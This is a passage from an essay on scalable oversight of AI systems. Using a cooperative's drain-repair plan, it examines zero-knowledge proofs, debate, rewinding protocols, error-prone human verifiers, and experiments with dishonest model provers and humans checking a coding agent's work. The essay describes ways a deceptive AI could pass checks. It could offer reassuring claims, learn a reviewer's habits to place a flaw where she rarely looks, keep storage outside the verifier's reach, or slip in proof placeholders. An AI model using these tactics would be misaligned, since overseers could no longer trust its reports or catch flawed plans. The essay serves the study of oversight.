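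Zero knowledge therefore rules out less than it seems to. The member can learn about the system's plan only what she could feasibly have computed from the list and the claim. She can still gain insight into the list, though the crew protocol by itself gives her none. If a system answered her question about the third crew before starting the protocol, she would be better informed, and the system would reveal no more of its plan.

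Full disclosure does not guarantee understanding either. A recent example comes from Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude completed a project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, producing about fourteen million lines of verified code. Reading it at one line per second for eight hours a day would take about 16 months. The code is fully disclosed, but people who understand why the theorem is true learned it from the human proof from the 1990s.

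Other machine proofs have no human-written original. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) discusses a 166-page machine-assembled proof that nobody is known to have read in full, and expects proofs that no one could take in during a lifetime. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) argues that a correct but incomprehensible Lean proof would not have the same value as one that people can follow. Yu (2025), in *Truth Without Comprehension*, sees such proofs as a sign of a coming crisis in mathematics. Strevens (2024) argues that even a person who has a correct explanation of something must still grasp it before she understands.

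Still, a full record that nobody understands is more useful to someone seeking understanding than a zero-knowledge exchange. In *Almost all primes are partially regular* (2026), an AI system called AxiomProver proved the main theorem and checked the proof in Lean, starting from only the statement in ordinary language. The resulting file was code for a checking program and read little like an explanation. The mathematicians wrote a readable paper from it, but this took much more than reformatting. A member with the 4,000-line assignment for the whole cooperative could likewise search it for patterns, or hire somebody to do so. Nobody can do this with the record of a zero-knowledge proof, because a simulator could have produced the same record without any assignment.

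### Counting bits of knowledge

Many exchanges reveal something without revealing everything, so cryptographers have also tried to measure how much knowledge a prover gives away, which they call knowledge complexity. Goldwasser and colleagues introduced the idea together with zero knowledge, but they dropped their first definition as inadequate.

Goldreich and Petrank explain a flaw in the first definition using a system that tosses a coin, then sends the entire assignment on heads and nothing on tails. By that definition, the system reveals at most one bit of knowledge, because a simulator that always sends nothing reproduces its behavior half the time. The definition gives the same result for a system that only reports whether a valid assignment exists, although that system surely reveals much less.

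Goldreich and Petrank compare several replacements. The one that they find most intuitive works like this:

- A prover P yields at most k bits of knowledge if whatever a verifier can efficiently compute by questioning P about a true claim, she can also efficiently compute with a helper who sends her at most k bits.

If k is zero, the helper sends nothing and the definition reduces to zero knowledge. Telling the member whether sites 1 and 4 share a crew reveals at most one bit. Giving the member the crew assignment for all 4,000 sites reveals at most 6,340 bits, because a message of that length can distinguish all 3^4,000 possible assignments.

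Another definition gives the simulator no help but lets it fail most of the time. If only a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of what it produces has to look like the real exchange, the prover yields k bits. A simulator that guesses the answer about sites 1 and 4 is right half the time, which again makes one bit. Goldreich and Petrank prove that this measure and a version of the helper measure never differ by more than a few bits:

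- (bits by fraction) − 1 ≤ (bits by helper) ≤ (bits by fraction) + 4.

The close agreement between two such different approaches is good evidence that the measure captures something real about computation, but the measure does not capture understanding. The answer about sites 3, 7 and 11 scores zero even though it explains why the district needs three crews, and the assignment for the whole cooperative may score thousands of bits without explaining anything.

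The plan in which the crews take turns shows why knowledge complexity and understanding differ. If taking turns worked for every list the cooperative drew up, a simulator could write out the assignment without help. The table and the sentence that explains it would then both have zero knowledge complexity, but a member who received the sentence would still understand more than one who received only the long table. Knowledge complexity compares what a verifier can compute before and after the exchange. It doesn't account for how the facts are arranged for her, which heavily affects a person's understanding.

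### Understanding the test instead of the plan

A defender of the protocol can reply that the member does understand something. She understands why the questioning would have exposed a bad plan, and she can answer what-if questions about that:

- If two of the 20 pairs had clashed instead of one, 135 rounds would have missed both less than one time in a million.
- If she had stopped after 50 rounds, a single clash would have escaped her about 8 percent of the time.
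- If the system had known her picks in advance, it could have passed every round with no valid assignment at all.

The reply is correct. By Woodward's test, the verifier understands how the verdict depends on the plan, her random choices and the locks. This can be called second-order understanding, because it concerns her evidence for the claim and doesn't explain the claim itself. Drivers can have it about a fuel gauge, an example the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses to distinguish what someone learns about from the means of learning about it. A driver who knows how the gauge works can tell when to believe it without knowing why the tank is half empty.

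The ability to catch a falsehood is also not enough for understanding by itself. According to the encyclopedia, Emily Sullivan argues that ordinary knowledge already requires this ability. For example, I know that a traffic light is red only if I would have noticed if it were green. Beyond this ability, the member has insight into why her method would have detected a bad plan, which makes her better at judging what she knows.

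Understanding the test is valuable partly because it tells a member when to withdraw her confidence. Aaronson points out that the map protocol is only as convincing as Arthur's belief that Merlin can't look into his study, by magic or by spying. A member who understands the test will therefore ask who supplied the software that tosses her coins, which she would have no reason to do if she had only heard that the plan passed.

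Mathematicians who rely on Lean are in a similar position. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes that the checking program is deliberately small so that people can audit it, and that they then need to trust only the checker, not the reasoning of the model that wrote the proof. It also describes an audit that rejected 19 of 44 proofs that Lean had compiled, because they contained a placeholder that tells Lean to assume the result. People who understand how the checker works know to look for that placeholder, even if they can't follow any of the proof.

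Second-order understanding also takes little effort to acquire. The explanation of the locked boxes is as short for 4,000 sites as for 12, and a member who has understood it once can use it again for next year's plan. To understand the plan itself, she would need a new explanation each year, and there may not be one she could follow.

But it doesn't help with the questions about site 7. When the weather or the budget forces a change, the member has to go back to the system and test the new plan, because she can't tell which changes are harmless. She also can't judge whether the plan achieves its result in a way she would object to.

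And she has second-order understanding only if she has followed how the test works. If a cryptographer assures her that 135 rounds are enough, she is in Grimm's position at the garage, with good reason to believe something she does not grasp. A member who can explain every step of the test faces a different risk, because she might feel that she understands the plan as well. The psychologist Frank Keil, whose work the encyclopedia cites, found that people often think they understand how a helicopter gets its lift or how pedals drive a bicycle when they don't. Asking the member which crew would lose a job if site 7 closed would quickly show whether she understands the plan.

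## Turning a plan into a claim that can be tested

An interactive proof starts from a claim that both sides already know. Completeness and soundness concern only that claim, so no protocol can prove a plan as such. To test a plan, the cooperative needs somebody to choose a property of it, write that property down precisely, fix the records it refers to, and make sure that the crews later carry out the same plan that passed. The first three steps produce the tested claim, the exact statement that the questioning establishes. A mistake at any of the four steps can leave the members with a valid proof of the wrong thing.

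### From a worry to a statement

Suppose that sites 1, 4, 7 and 10 in the 12-site district lie under roads that the cooperative may close only at night, and the system assigns all four to crew A. The plan respects all 20 forbidden pairs and would pass any number of rounds, yet crew A works every night shift and the other crews work none. The proof is sound, but nobody chose to test how the night shifts were divided, which is what mattered to crew A. The members wouldn't discover the problem during the questioning either, because the list never pairs two of these four sites, so no member ever opens the boxes for two of them in the same round.

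Once somebody has thought of the problem, the members can easily fix it by adding the condition that no crew gets more than two of the four night sites. A computer that has the assignment can check this quickly, so if the system has a plan that meets both conditions, it can prove them together in zero knowledge.

Even when the members choose the right property, the formal claim may not express it. The cooperative wants nobody to inspect his own work, but the formal claim is only that two lines of the plan carry different crew letters. If the plan moves the foreman of crew A to crew B in June, he may inspect a drain in July that he repaired in May, even though the letters differ. The claim that no two paired sites share a crew is also true of a plan that gives half the sites no crew. The protocol with the boxes excludes this because every slip must carry an A, B or C, but a claim about the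 complete plan has to include the condition that every site has a crew. Mathematicians have the same difficulty with proof assistants. Zhang and colleagues point out that when software turns an informal argument into formal steps, a proof assistant can check every step exactly even though the formal theorem differs from what the person meant.

A precise claim also refers to records. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an organizer wants to know whether a conference schedule has conflicts. She picks one of its J requirements at random and compares the relevant entries with fixed records of speakers and rooms. A schedule with a conflict fails this check with probability at least 1/J, however the system answers. But the records have to be complete and stay the same during the review.

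The cooperative's record is its list of forbidden pairs. Suppose the clerk forgot one pair, equally likely to be any of the 46 pairs missing from the small district's list. In 18 of those 46, the sites share a crew, so there is a 39 percent chance that the plan breaks the real rule, even though all 135 rounds would succeed. The cooperative should therefore draw up the list itself, publish it before the system starts planning, and check it at least as carefully as it questions the system.

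### Holding the crews to the plan that passed

If the system commits to its complete plan before the questioning, the proof is about one specific plan. The crews still need a way to tell whether their orders come from that plan.

A hash tree provides one. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and if the function is good, nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same fingerprint. To keep the plan's 4,000 site entries secret, the system adds random bits to each one before taking its fingerprint. It then joins the fingerprints in pairs, takes the fingerprint of each pair, and repeats this until only one is left, called the root. The members write the root into the minutes of the meeting, and the system proves its claim about the plan that produces that root. Later, the foreman at a site receives the entry for his job, its random bits, and the 12 fingerprints he needs to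 recompute the root. If his result differs from the root in the minutes, his order doesn't come from the approved plan.

*How to Avoid Debate* defines this binding property to mean that an efficient cheater has only a negligible chance of opening the same position in two ways. The guarantee doesn't cover a cheater with unlimited computing power.

The number of orders checked also matters. If the system changes 40 of the 4,000 orders and the clerk checks 300 random ones against the root, he misses all 40 about 4 percent of the time. He would miss a single changed order more than 92 percent of the time, so every foreman should check his own.

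Even then, the root only ties the orders to the plan. A foreman can receive the right order and drive to the wrong field, which only an on-site inspection will reveal. And if half a crew falls ill in August, somebody has to change the plan. The cooperative can ask for a new root and proof each time. Or it can approve in advance a rule for making changes, and the claim to test is then that every plan the rule can produce respects the list.

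### Records, forecasts and opinions

Some of the members' questions have definite answers that anyone with the plan and the records could work out: whether paired sites share a crew, whether the total cost is below the budget, how many nights each crew works. Interactive proofs were designed to check claims about such answers. Zhang and colleagues' model covers only statements that are decidably true or false, and the statement stays the same throughout the review.

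The members also want to know whether the work will finish before the autumn rains. They can't settle this from any record available on the day of the vote, but the system can prove a related claim about a calculation, for example that the plan finishes by the end of October in at least 950 of 1,000 simulated seasons. The members should choose the weather model themselves and toss the coins used to generate the seasons only after the system has committed to its plan. Otherwise the system could fit the plan to those 1,000 seasons.

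The proof may then have an error below one in a million, but the forecast is far less certain. Even if the weather model is right, the work runs late about one year in 20. If the members give the model an 80 percent chance of being right, and the work a 50 percent chance of finishing on time if the model is wrong, they should put the overall chance of finishing on time at 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 86 percent. Further rounds of questioning won't raise that figure.

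Other claims depend on what the members think. An access track across a family's land is acceptable if the members would accept it, and a survey map can't show whether they would. They could replace the question with a measurable one, such as whether the track stays 30 meters from any house, but the new wording may again miss what they meant.

Hammond and Adam-Day study tasks of this kind, such as checking code against a description that relies on ordinary language and unstated knowledge of the world. They assume it is impractical to turn the description into a formal specification. Their verifier learns from examples with known answers how to question the prover. Where safety is critical, they would prefer to minimize its worst-case error rather than its average error. A verifier that is right on average may still accept particular bad plans, and a dishonest system has a reason to look for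 them. The alternative is to leave the judgement to people and find a protocol in which they answer only a few questions.

### Human judgement as an oracle

Suppose the cooperative wants to settle the tracks as follows. For each site, it asks whether the members would accept the proposed track. If they wouldn't, it asks about the next-best track, trying at most three tracks per site, and adjusts the dates and costs. The plan passes if at least 3,000 of the 4,000 sites end up with an accepted track and the total stays within the budget. Checking every site this way takes between 4,000 and 12,000 judgements.

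Computer scientists model the source of these judgements as an oracle, a function that answers any question but whose inner workings nobody can inspect. An oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, and its answer counts as correct by definition. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with their own model, in which a person checks facts and may get them wrong. A proof system relativizes if its guarantees hold for any oracle. *How to Avoid Debate* quotes the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team as saying that only results that relativize are relevant to AI safety.

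The classical proofs with one prover do not relativize. One theorem is that a verifier can settle, by questioning a prover, every claim a computer could settle with moderate memory. Its proof depends on turning the computation into arithmetic. True becomes 1, false becomes 0, "x and y" becomes x·y, and "not x" becomes 1 − x. This turns the whole computation into a polynomial, and the verifier asks for its value at numbers other than 0 and 1, such as 17. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so the verifier is very likely to catch a false answer. But this method requires a formula for every step of the computation. Nobody has one for the members' opinion of a track, and it makes no sense to ask what they would think of the track if some yes-or-no fact about it had the value 17. Translating checkable claims into three-coloring has the same problem, because it requires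 access to every step of the checking program.

A cleverer protocol can't remove the obstacle in general. *How to Avoid Debate* cites a result by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no relativizing interactive proof works for all computations with an oracle. A plan that passes only when all 4,000 first-choice tracks are acceptable shows why. If one track is bad, the answers about the other 3,999 don't reveal it, so members who judge 400 tracks at random find it 10 percent of the time.

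A second AI system could help by pointing to the bad track, so that the members need to judge only that one. This is the idea behind debate, whose main theorem does relativize. Hammond and Adam-Day report a later result by Brown-Cohen and colleagues that, under suitable assumptions, a constant number of human judgements is enough to verify any polynomial-time computation. But the second system has to be as capable as the first, and one of the two has to argue for the truth. Even then, a dishonest debater may build an argument whose flaw its opponent can't find.

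### One prover and a sample of judgements

*How to Avoid Debate*, published in July 2026, avoids the need for the second system by restricting the claims. Its protocols are doubly efficient, meaning an honest prover needs only a feasible amount of computation and the verifier needs much less. Most of them require the computation to be robust. A computation is ε-robust if its result stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong.

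A simplified case, without the alternative tracks or the budget, shows why this helps. The system claims that the members would accept at least 3,000 of the 4,000 first-choice tracks, but they would accept only 2,600. To make its claim look true, the system has to misreport 400 answers, or 10 percent. If the members judge 66 random tracks themselves and compare the results with the reported answers, the chance that they miss every false answer is less than one in a thousand. If they would accept 2,990 tracks, the system has to misreport only ten answers, and the same level of confidence takes about 2,000 judgements. The number of judgements therefore depends much more on how close the true number is to the claimed one than on the size of the plan.

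With alternative tracks, a false answer also changes which questions come next. One of the paper's protocols handles this in four steps:

1. The system carries out the whole computation and records every question and answer.
2. It commits to the record with a hash tree and sends the root.
3. It proves, with a standard cryptographic method, that it knows a record with this root and that the computation, run with the recorded answers, asks exactly the recorded questions and gives the claimed result.
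4. The verifier picks 2/ε random positions in the record. The system opens them, and people answer those questions afresh. A single mismatch means rejection.

For ε = 0.1, people answer 20 questions per run. By the theorem, the chance of accepting a false claim is at most 1/2 in each run, so 20 runs, with 400 judgements in all, bring it below one in a million. The theorem assumes that the system can't break the hash function. Another protocol in the paper uses checksums instead of a hash tree and works even against a system with unlimited computing power. In that protocol, the number of judgements also grows with the number of levels at which later questions depend on earlier answers. The tracks have three such levels.

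The paper's most efficient protocol makes a single query and doesn't require a robust computation, but the oracle must be a polynomial of low degree that the parties can evaluate at any number in a finite field. A database can be converted into this form, but there is no known way to convert the members' opinions, so this protocol is little help with the tracks. The paper presents it as a step toward oracles that simple machine learning models could imitate.

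The robustness assumption is natural for human judgement, because a result that flips when a few people change their minds isn't worth much. The paper suggests asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. The assumption that the honest system can consult the oracle as often as it likes seems harder to satisfy. A real system would have to predict thousands of human answers, because asking for them would defeat the purpose. If its predictions were right 98 percent of the time, it would get through 66 comparisons without a mismatch only about 26 percent of the time. The theorems don't cover an honest system that predicts imperfectly, and a rule that tolerated some mismatches would need its own analysis.

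### Rewinding the system

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, October 2026) proposes that the verifier return an AI system to a saved state and ask it a different question, as the knowledge extractor does in theory. This is possible because the system runs on a computer.

Rewinding replaces the commitment. The system works out its record of questions and answers and encodes it, but doesn't send it. Whenever the verifier needs to read a symbol of the encoded record, it returns the system to the moment when the record was complete and asks for that symbol. The system has no memory of the verifier's other requests, so it can't adapt its answer to them and can do no better than a system that wrote everything down in advance. The verifier then samples the recorded judgements and compares them with what people say, as before.

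The main theorem again concerns ε-robust computations. The verifier first reads the description of the computation once. After that, its running time depends almost entirely on the length of the input and output and on 1/ε. An honest system always convinces the verifier, while a dishonest one succeeds with probability at most 1/3, even with unlimited computing power. Each run samples about 1.8/ε judgements, or 18 when ε = 0.1. At that value, 13 runs use 234 judgements and reduce a dishonest system's chance of success to below one in a million.

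| Protocol | Judgements needed | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| *How to Avoid Debate*, hash tree | 2/ε per run, error at most 1/2 | Robust computation; the prover can't break the hash function |
| *How to Avoid Debate*, checksums | Roughly proportional to levels/ε | Robust computation |
| *How to Avoid Debate*, polynomial oracle | 1 query | Oracle is a low-degree polynomial; a standard cryptographic assumption |
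| Guan and colleagues | About 1.8/ε per run, error at most 1/3 | Robust computation; the verifier can fully rewind the prover |
| Debate | Constant number | Two equally capable systems, one of them truthful |

Guan and colleagues stress that the guarantee fails if the system has any storage that the verifier doesn't rewind, such as a file on another machine. The members, or somebody they trust, must therefore control the computer, which they don't if the firm runs the system in its own data center. Rewinding also conflicts with secrecy, since a member who could rewind the system could extract the whole assignment in the crew protocol. None of these 2026 protocols is designed for zero knowledge in any case, since the verifier sees some of the recorded answers and the plan that it puts into the computation.

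Guan and colleagues also measured how many queries and how much time their protocol requires. The oracle was a program that guesses a handwritten digit from six of its pixels and is right 59.4 percent of the time. Each computation queried the oracle on many random sets of pixels from one image and took a majority vote. As the number of queries in the computation grew from 256 to about 67 million, the verifier's median number of queries stayed between 74 and 80. At the largest size, the verifier took about an eighth as long as a direct computation, while the prover took about 60 times as long.

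The experiment shows that the number of queries can stay flat as the computation grows. It provides little evidence about human judgement, because no people took part and the researchers had selected images for which the vote was robust. They measured resource use only with honest provers. They also acknowledge that a verifier could have estimated such a vote without a prover by sampling about the same number of answers. The same is true of the members and their first-choice tracks. The protocol becomes useful when later questions depend on earlier answers, as with the alternative tracks, or when the computation processes the answers further, but the experiment tested neither case.

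### Who chooses the claim

In both papers, the verifier has a description of the computation to be checked. *How to Avoid Debate* lists the case where the verifier has no such description as an open problem. That case is common in practice. Few members could write down what makes a plan for 4,000 drains good, so they may be tempted to let the system propose the claim as well as prove it.

Suppose a member complains about night work and the system offers to prove that no crew works two nights in a row. The claim is precise and relevant, and the system passes every test, but crew A still works every night shift, with a day off after each. Soundness gives no protection here, because the claim is true. The system doesn't have to be malicious to do this. If its developers reward it for getting plans approved, it may learn to offer claims that reassure people and that its plans happen to satisfy.

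The members can guard against this by choosing the claims themselves, but it matters when they announce them. If the system knows the claims before it plans, it will satisfy those and may neglect everything else. If it has to commit to the plan first, it can't tailor the plan to the claims, just as it can't prepare for questions that depend on secret coin tosses. Suppose the members list 50 properties they care about, and the plan fails five of them. If the system chooses which ten to prove, it will choose ten that hold. If the members draw ten at random after the system has committed, they have a 69 percent chance of finding at least one failure.

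But their list has to contain the right properties. The plan may still send excavators through an orchard in blossom, and no draw from the list will reveal this unless somebody, most likely the orchard's owner, thought to include blossom time among the 50 properties.

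## When the verifier is a person who tires and makes mistakes

So far, we have assumed that the member carries out every check perfectly, comparing two labels as carefully in round 135 as in round 1. That was a fair assumption about the verifier of 1985, which was an algorithm. A volunteer at the end of a long meeting may accept two slips that are both labeled B, or misread a C and reject a plan that has nothing wrong with it. Zhang and colleagues work out which guarantees remain when the verifier makes such mistakes and an honest system sometimes answers badly.

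### Missed flaws and botched checks

A false claim can survive a check because the question didn't touch the flaw, or because the person overlooked the flaw in the answer. The model has a number for each:

- q: if the claim is false and the person carries out the check correctly, the claim passes with probability at most q, however the system answers.
- c: the person carries out the check correctly with probability at least c.

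A check exposes a false claim if the question hits the flaw and the person does her part, which happens with probability at least c(1 − q). A false claim therefore passes with probability at most

- 1 − c(1 − q).

The formula covers the worst case, in which every botched check lets the false claim through.

In the 12-site district, q is 0.95, as in the crew protocol. If the member gets nine checks in ten right, then c = 0.9 and the combined bound is 1 − 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.955. To bring the chance of accepting a bad plan below 0.001, she now needs 151 rounds, 16 more than if she made no mistakes.

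The length of the list and the random choice of pairs determine q, but c depends on the member. The value of c also has to hold at every point in the review, and against a system that answers truthfully but arranges its answers to be hard to check. Zhang and colleagues point out that an average success rate from a group of volunteers doesn't establish such a bound.

### Multiplying evidence up to a threshold

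In the crew protocol, every check is equally strong, so the member can fix the number of rounds in advance. In other reviews, some checks are stronger than others, and she may want to choose her next question in light of the last answer and stop as soon as she has seen enough. The model therefore keeps a running score:

1. The member chooses δ, the chance of accepting a false claim that she is willing to tolerate. The score starts at 1.
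2. Each passed check multiplies the score by 1/(1 − c(1 − q)), with the values of q and c for that check.
3. A failed check ends the review, and she rejects the claim.
4. She accepts the claim once the score reaches 1/δ. If she runs out of rounds before that, she rejects it.

For δ = 0.05, the threshold is 20. If a false claim passes a check at most half the time, each passed check doubles the score, so five passed checks are enough.

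The rule works because the score behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets all of it, in every round, that the check will pass. If the claim is false, she never gains on average, whatever the system answers and whichever check she chooses next. A check that doubles her money passes at most half the time and otherwise leaves her with nothing, while a weaker check passes more often but pays proportionately less.

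Suppose she stops as soon as she has 20 dollars. If her chance of reaching that sum were above 1/20, she would end up with more than one dollar on average, which is impossible. By the same argument, a false claim reaches the threshold 1/δ with probability at most δ. This is an instance of Ville's inequality, and it holds even if the rounds depend on one another.

The chance that a claim is true depends on both its score and how often the system makes false claims, so a score of 20 doesn't mean the claim is 95 percent likely to be true.

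### How a good plan can fail

The rule that protects the members against bad plans can also make them reject good ones. In every round, an honest system may give an answer that doesn't settle the question, and the member may botch a check that should have passed. If the system answers adequately with probability at least a, the model guarantees acceptance of a true claim after n checks only with probability

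- (a × c)ⁿ.

For the member with c = 0.9 and a flawless system, the guaranteed minimum chance of accepting a good plan after 151 rounds is about one in eight million. Her actual chance is higher if some of her mistakes are harmless, for example if she misreads a C as an A when the other slip says B. But even for a member who makes one mistake in a thousand checks, the guaranteed minimum over 135 rounds is only 87 percent. If the member makes no mistakes but the system answers adequately 99 percent of the time, the minimum over the same 135 rounds is 26 percent.

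She can improve these odds by looking at the slips again before she rejects a plan. A good plan should never fail a check, so this takes little time, and it corrects most misreadings. The second look is then part of the check, so c has to describe the whole procedure.

A review must be long enough to keep the risk of approving a false claim acceptably low, and short enough to do the same for the risk of rejecting a true one. In one of the paper's illustrations, q is 0.2, and c starts at 0.985 and falls by 0.001 with each check, as it might when a reviewer tires. If the reviewer accepts a 10 percent risk of approving a false claim and a 20 percent risk of rejecting a true one, any length from 2 to 11 checks meets both targets. In other cases, no length does.

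### A conference schedule and a matrix

The conference schedule is such a case. Its ten sessions produce 100 requirements, of which ten cover the availability of speakers and rooms and 90 rule out overlaps between pairs of sessions. A random check of one requirement therefore has q = 0.99. With c = 0.9, the combined bound is 0.991, and a passed check raises the score by less than 1 percent.

The organizer has time for 20 checks. If all 20 succeed, her score is about 1.2. She needs a score of 20 for δ = 0.05, which would take 332 successful checks. If she draws only a fifth of her questions at random and otherwise follows her hunches, she would need 1,663. Over 332 checks, the guaranteed probability that she accepts a schedule without conflicts falls below one in a trillion.

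She would do better to check all 100 requirements once, which shows whether they are all met if she makes no mistakes. Random checks are practical for people only when each one has a good chance of exposing a flaw, even if there is only one.

Freivalds's 1977 check on matrix multiplication has this property. Suppose the system claims that A times B equals C, where each is a matrix, or table of numbers, with 20 rows and 20 columns. The reviewer picks a random list t of 20 zeros and ones, and compares C times t with A times (B times t). If a column of C has a wrong entry, the matching entry of t is equally likely to be zero or one, and the two results can agree for at most one of those values, whatever the other columns contribute. The check therefore misses one wrong entry among 400 at most half the time, so q = 1/2.

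Zhang and colleagues compare five such checks with a single full multiplication, under the same total effort and with the same calculating tool. They allow a 5 percent risk of accepting a wrong result and a 10 percent risk of rejecting a correct one:

| Review | Risk of accepting a wrong result, at most | Chance of accepting a correct result, at least | Meets both targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five random checks | 3.3% | 91.1% | Yes |
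| One full multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% | No |

The full multiplication would be exact if the reviewer made no mistakes, but in the model she has a 6.2 percent chance of making one. Five is the only number of random checks that keeps both kinds of error low enough. With four, the risk of accepting a wrong result is 6.5 percent, which is too high. With six, the guaranteed chance of accepting a correct result falls below 90 percent.

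The numbers for the human reviewer did not come from an experiment. In the model, c rises with effort and expertise and falls exponentially with the "cognitive load" of a check, meaning how much a person has to read and keep in mind. The paper assumes a load of 0.20 for the full multiplication and between 0.010 and 0.014 for each random check. With a load of 0.10, the full multiplication would also meet both targets. The example therefore shows that splitting up a review can help, but does not show whether it would help real people.

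An older experiment, run by Saunders and colleagues in 2020, gives some reason for doubt. Each judge evaluated only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but Zhang and colleagues report that the verdicts on single steps varied widely and that the combined verdict was unreliable. A step that looks easy may be hard to judge without the rest of the argument.

### Questions that explain but prove nothing

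A member may also want to ask clarifying questions that don't test the plan, such as why crew A works at night. The model allows them, but the answers don't change the score, because a false claim can come with as good an explanation as a true one. Each question still uses up a round, so the member has to divide the same attention between testing the plan and understanding it.

Suppose a member can manage 20 exchanges in an evening. Her check exposes a false claim at least one time in four when she carries it out correctly, which she does 98 percent of the time. For δ = 0.05 she needs 11 passed checks, which leaves nine exchanges for questions about the plan. For δ = 0.01 she needs 17, which leaves three. The member who learned from sites 3, 7 and 11 why her district needs a third crew could have spent that exchange on a check instead.

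Clarifying questions can still help with testing, because an explanation may direct the verifier to a suspicious entry. They might also make her better at the checks themselves, since she is less likely to misread the records if she knows how they work. The model doesn't account for this improvement, because it treats her knowledge and skill as fixed and requires the values of c before the review starts. A few early questions about the records may well be worth the rounds they use, but determining how many to ask requires measuring how much they improve her accuracy.

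### Dice instead of hunches

The crew protocol requires the member to pick her pairs at random. If she picks freely, the value q = 0.95 no longer holds, even though the system locks its boxes before she chooses. A dishonest system that can predict her habits will put its clash where she is least likely to look. Suppose she picks a certain pair only 1 percent of the time, and the plan's only clash is there. The plan then survives 135 rounds 26 percent of the time, and it always survives if she never picks that pair.

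The system can exploit this by learning her habits, without predicting any particular question. She might favor sites near her own farm, or avoid a pair she has just tested because repeating it feels like a waste, and she may not be aware of these habits herself. A system with the minutes of earlier meetings could learn them, and a more capable one might infer them from general patterns in human behavior.

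The cooperative can avoid this problem with a twenty-sided die. After the system has locked the boxes, the member rolls the die out of its sight, and the number determines which pair she opens. All 20 pairs are then equally likely, however well the system can predict her own choices.

She can still follow some of her hunches. Zhang and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds if each round uses a random check with a probability fixed beforehand and the system can't tell from the question whether it was random. If she tosses a coin in every round to decide between the die and her own choice, a bad plan fails a round with probability at least 0.025 instead of 0.05, so the same confidence takes 273 rounds instead of 135. A hunch may find a clash much sooner than the die, but the guarantee can't be based on this, because a cunning system could have arranged the plan so that her hunches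 never find one.

### One model questioning another

In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) tested this back-and-forth with one language model as the prover and a second as the verifier. The prover answered a multiple-choice question and supported its answer with three to five short claims. The verifier then accepted the answer, rejected it or challenged the weakest claim, usually for up to 12 turns. The researchers measured the accuracy of the answers that the verifier accepted and the prover never changed.

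Zhang and colleagues analyze runs on two sets of questions. The first is GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The second is 513 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test of expert knowledge. The table leaves out one pair of models on the second set because the records for that pair are incomplete.

| Questions | Prover and verifier | Correct if accepted unchanged | Correct otherwise | Wrong first answers accepted | Right first answers accepted |
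|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93.5% | 51.1% | 7 of 47 | 101 of 151 |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 97.6% | 62.8% | 2 of 45 | 83 of 153 |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 97.3% | 90.7% | 3 of 8 | 109 of 190 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2% | 22.3% | 134 of 417 | 24 of 96 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.0% | 31.0% | 110 of 298 | 158 of 215 |

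On GPQA Diamond, two of the three verifiers clearly separated better answers from worse ones. Here too, caution meant that they failed to accept between a third and a half of the correct first answers. The exact figures are less certain than the pattern. For Sonnet and Haiku, Sedoc and colleagues report 84.2 percent accuracy among accepted answers, or 89.9 percent when the verifier had to challenge the prover before accepting. Asking Sonnet the same question eight times and keeping only unanimous answers gave 91.5 percent, so it is unclear how much the questioning added.

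On Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones, although the difference in accuracy between accepted and other answers could be due to chance. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged answers it half understood and accepted those it couldn't judge at all. A member could do the same by questioning the system about drainage, which she knows, and letting the cost calculations pass. The stronger pair did much better overall, but its pattern reversed on the 25 engineering questions, where accepted answers were right 31 percent of the time and the rest 56 percent.

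In these runs the prover defended the answer it thought best. Zhang and colleagues also tested a dishonest prover. They gave Sonnet the correct answer to each GPQA Diamond question and told it to defend a wrong one, while Haiku questioned it without knowing this. Haiku accepted 12 of the 198 wrong answers, or 6.1 percent. When they also told Sonnet that its questioner was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defense, Haiku accepted 18, or 9.1 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

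These rates are encouraging, but they come from two instructions to one model, so they don't estimate q, which has to cover every strategy a prover might use. The verifier also ran no prescribed checks and kept no score. No people took part, so the simulations don't indicate how often a person would carry out a check correctly.

### People questioning an AI adviser

In 2023, Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and a less capable judge questions it before deciding. Zhang and colleagues summarize this work and two similar studies from 2024, which used human judges, language models or both. When the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, judges were less accurate than those who heard two models debate. In what the summary calls human consultancies, many errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

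The judges in these experiments asked whatever they liked, and no question had a known chance of exposing a wrong answer. The results therefore show only how people fare when they rely on their impression of a conversation. The experiments didn't test random checks against fixed records, which give an adviser much less opportunity to influence the judge.

In later experiments, people check an AI agent's finished work. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people with at least basic programming skills to complete six small tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, an error that the automatic tests didn't catch. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

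Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence that the solution met all requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Confidence was nearly as high when they missed a defect as when they caught it, so a member's confidence would be a poor guide to whether she has checked the plan well. Time was a better guide, since participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others.

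The 39 percent success rate is closer to the combined chance c(1 − q) than to c, because participants had to think of a revealing test themselves as well as carry it out. The rate varied from 8 percent on one task to 75 percent on another, and from 17 percent among beginners to 57 percent among advanced programmers. A cooperative that used the average would badly overrate some members on some questions.

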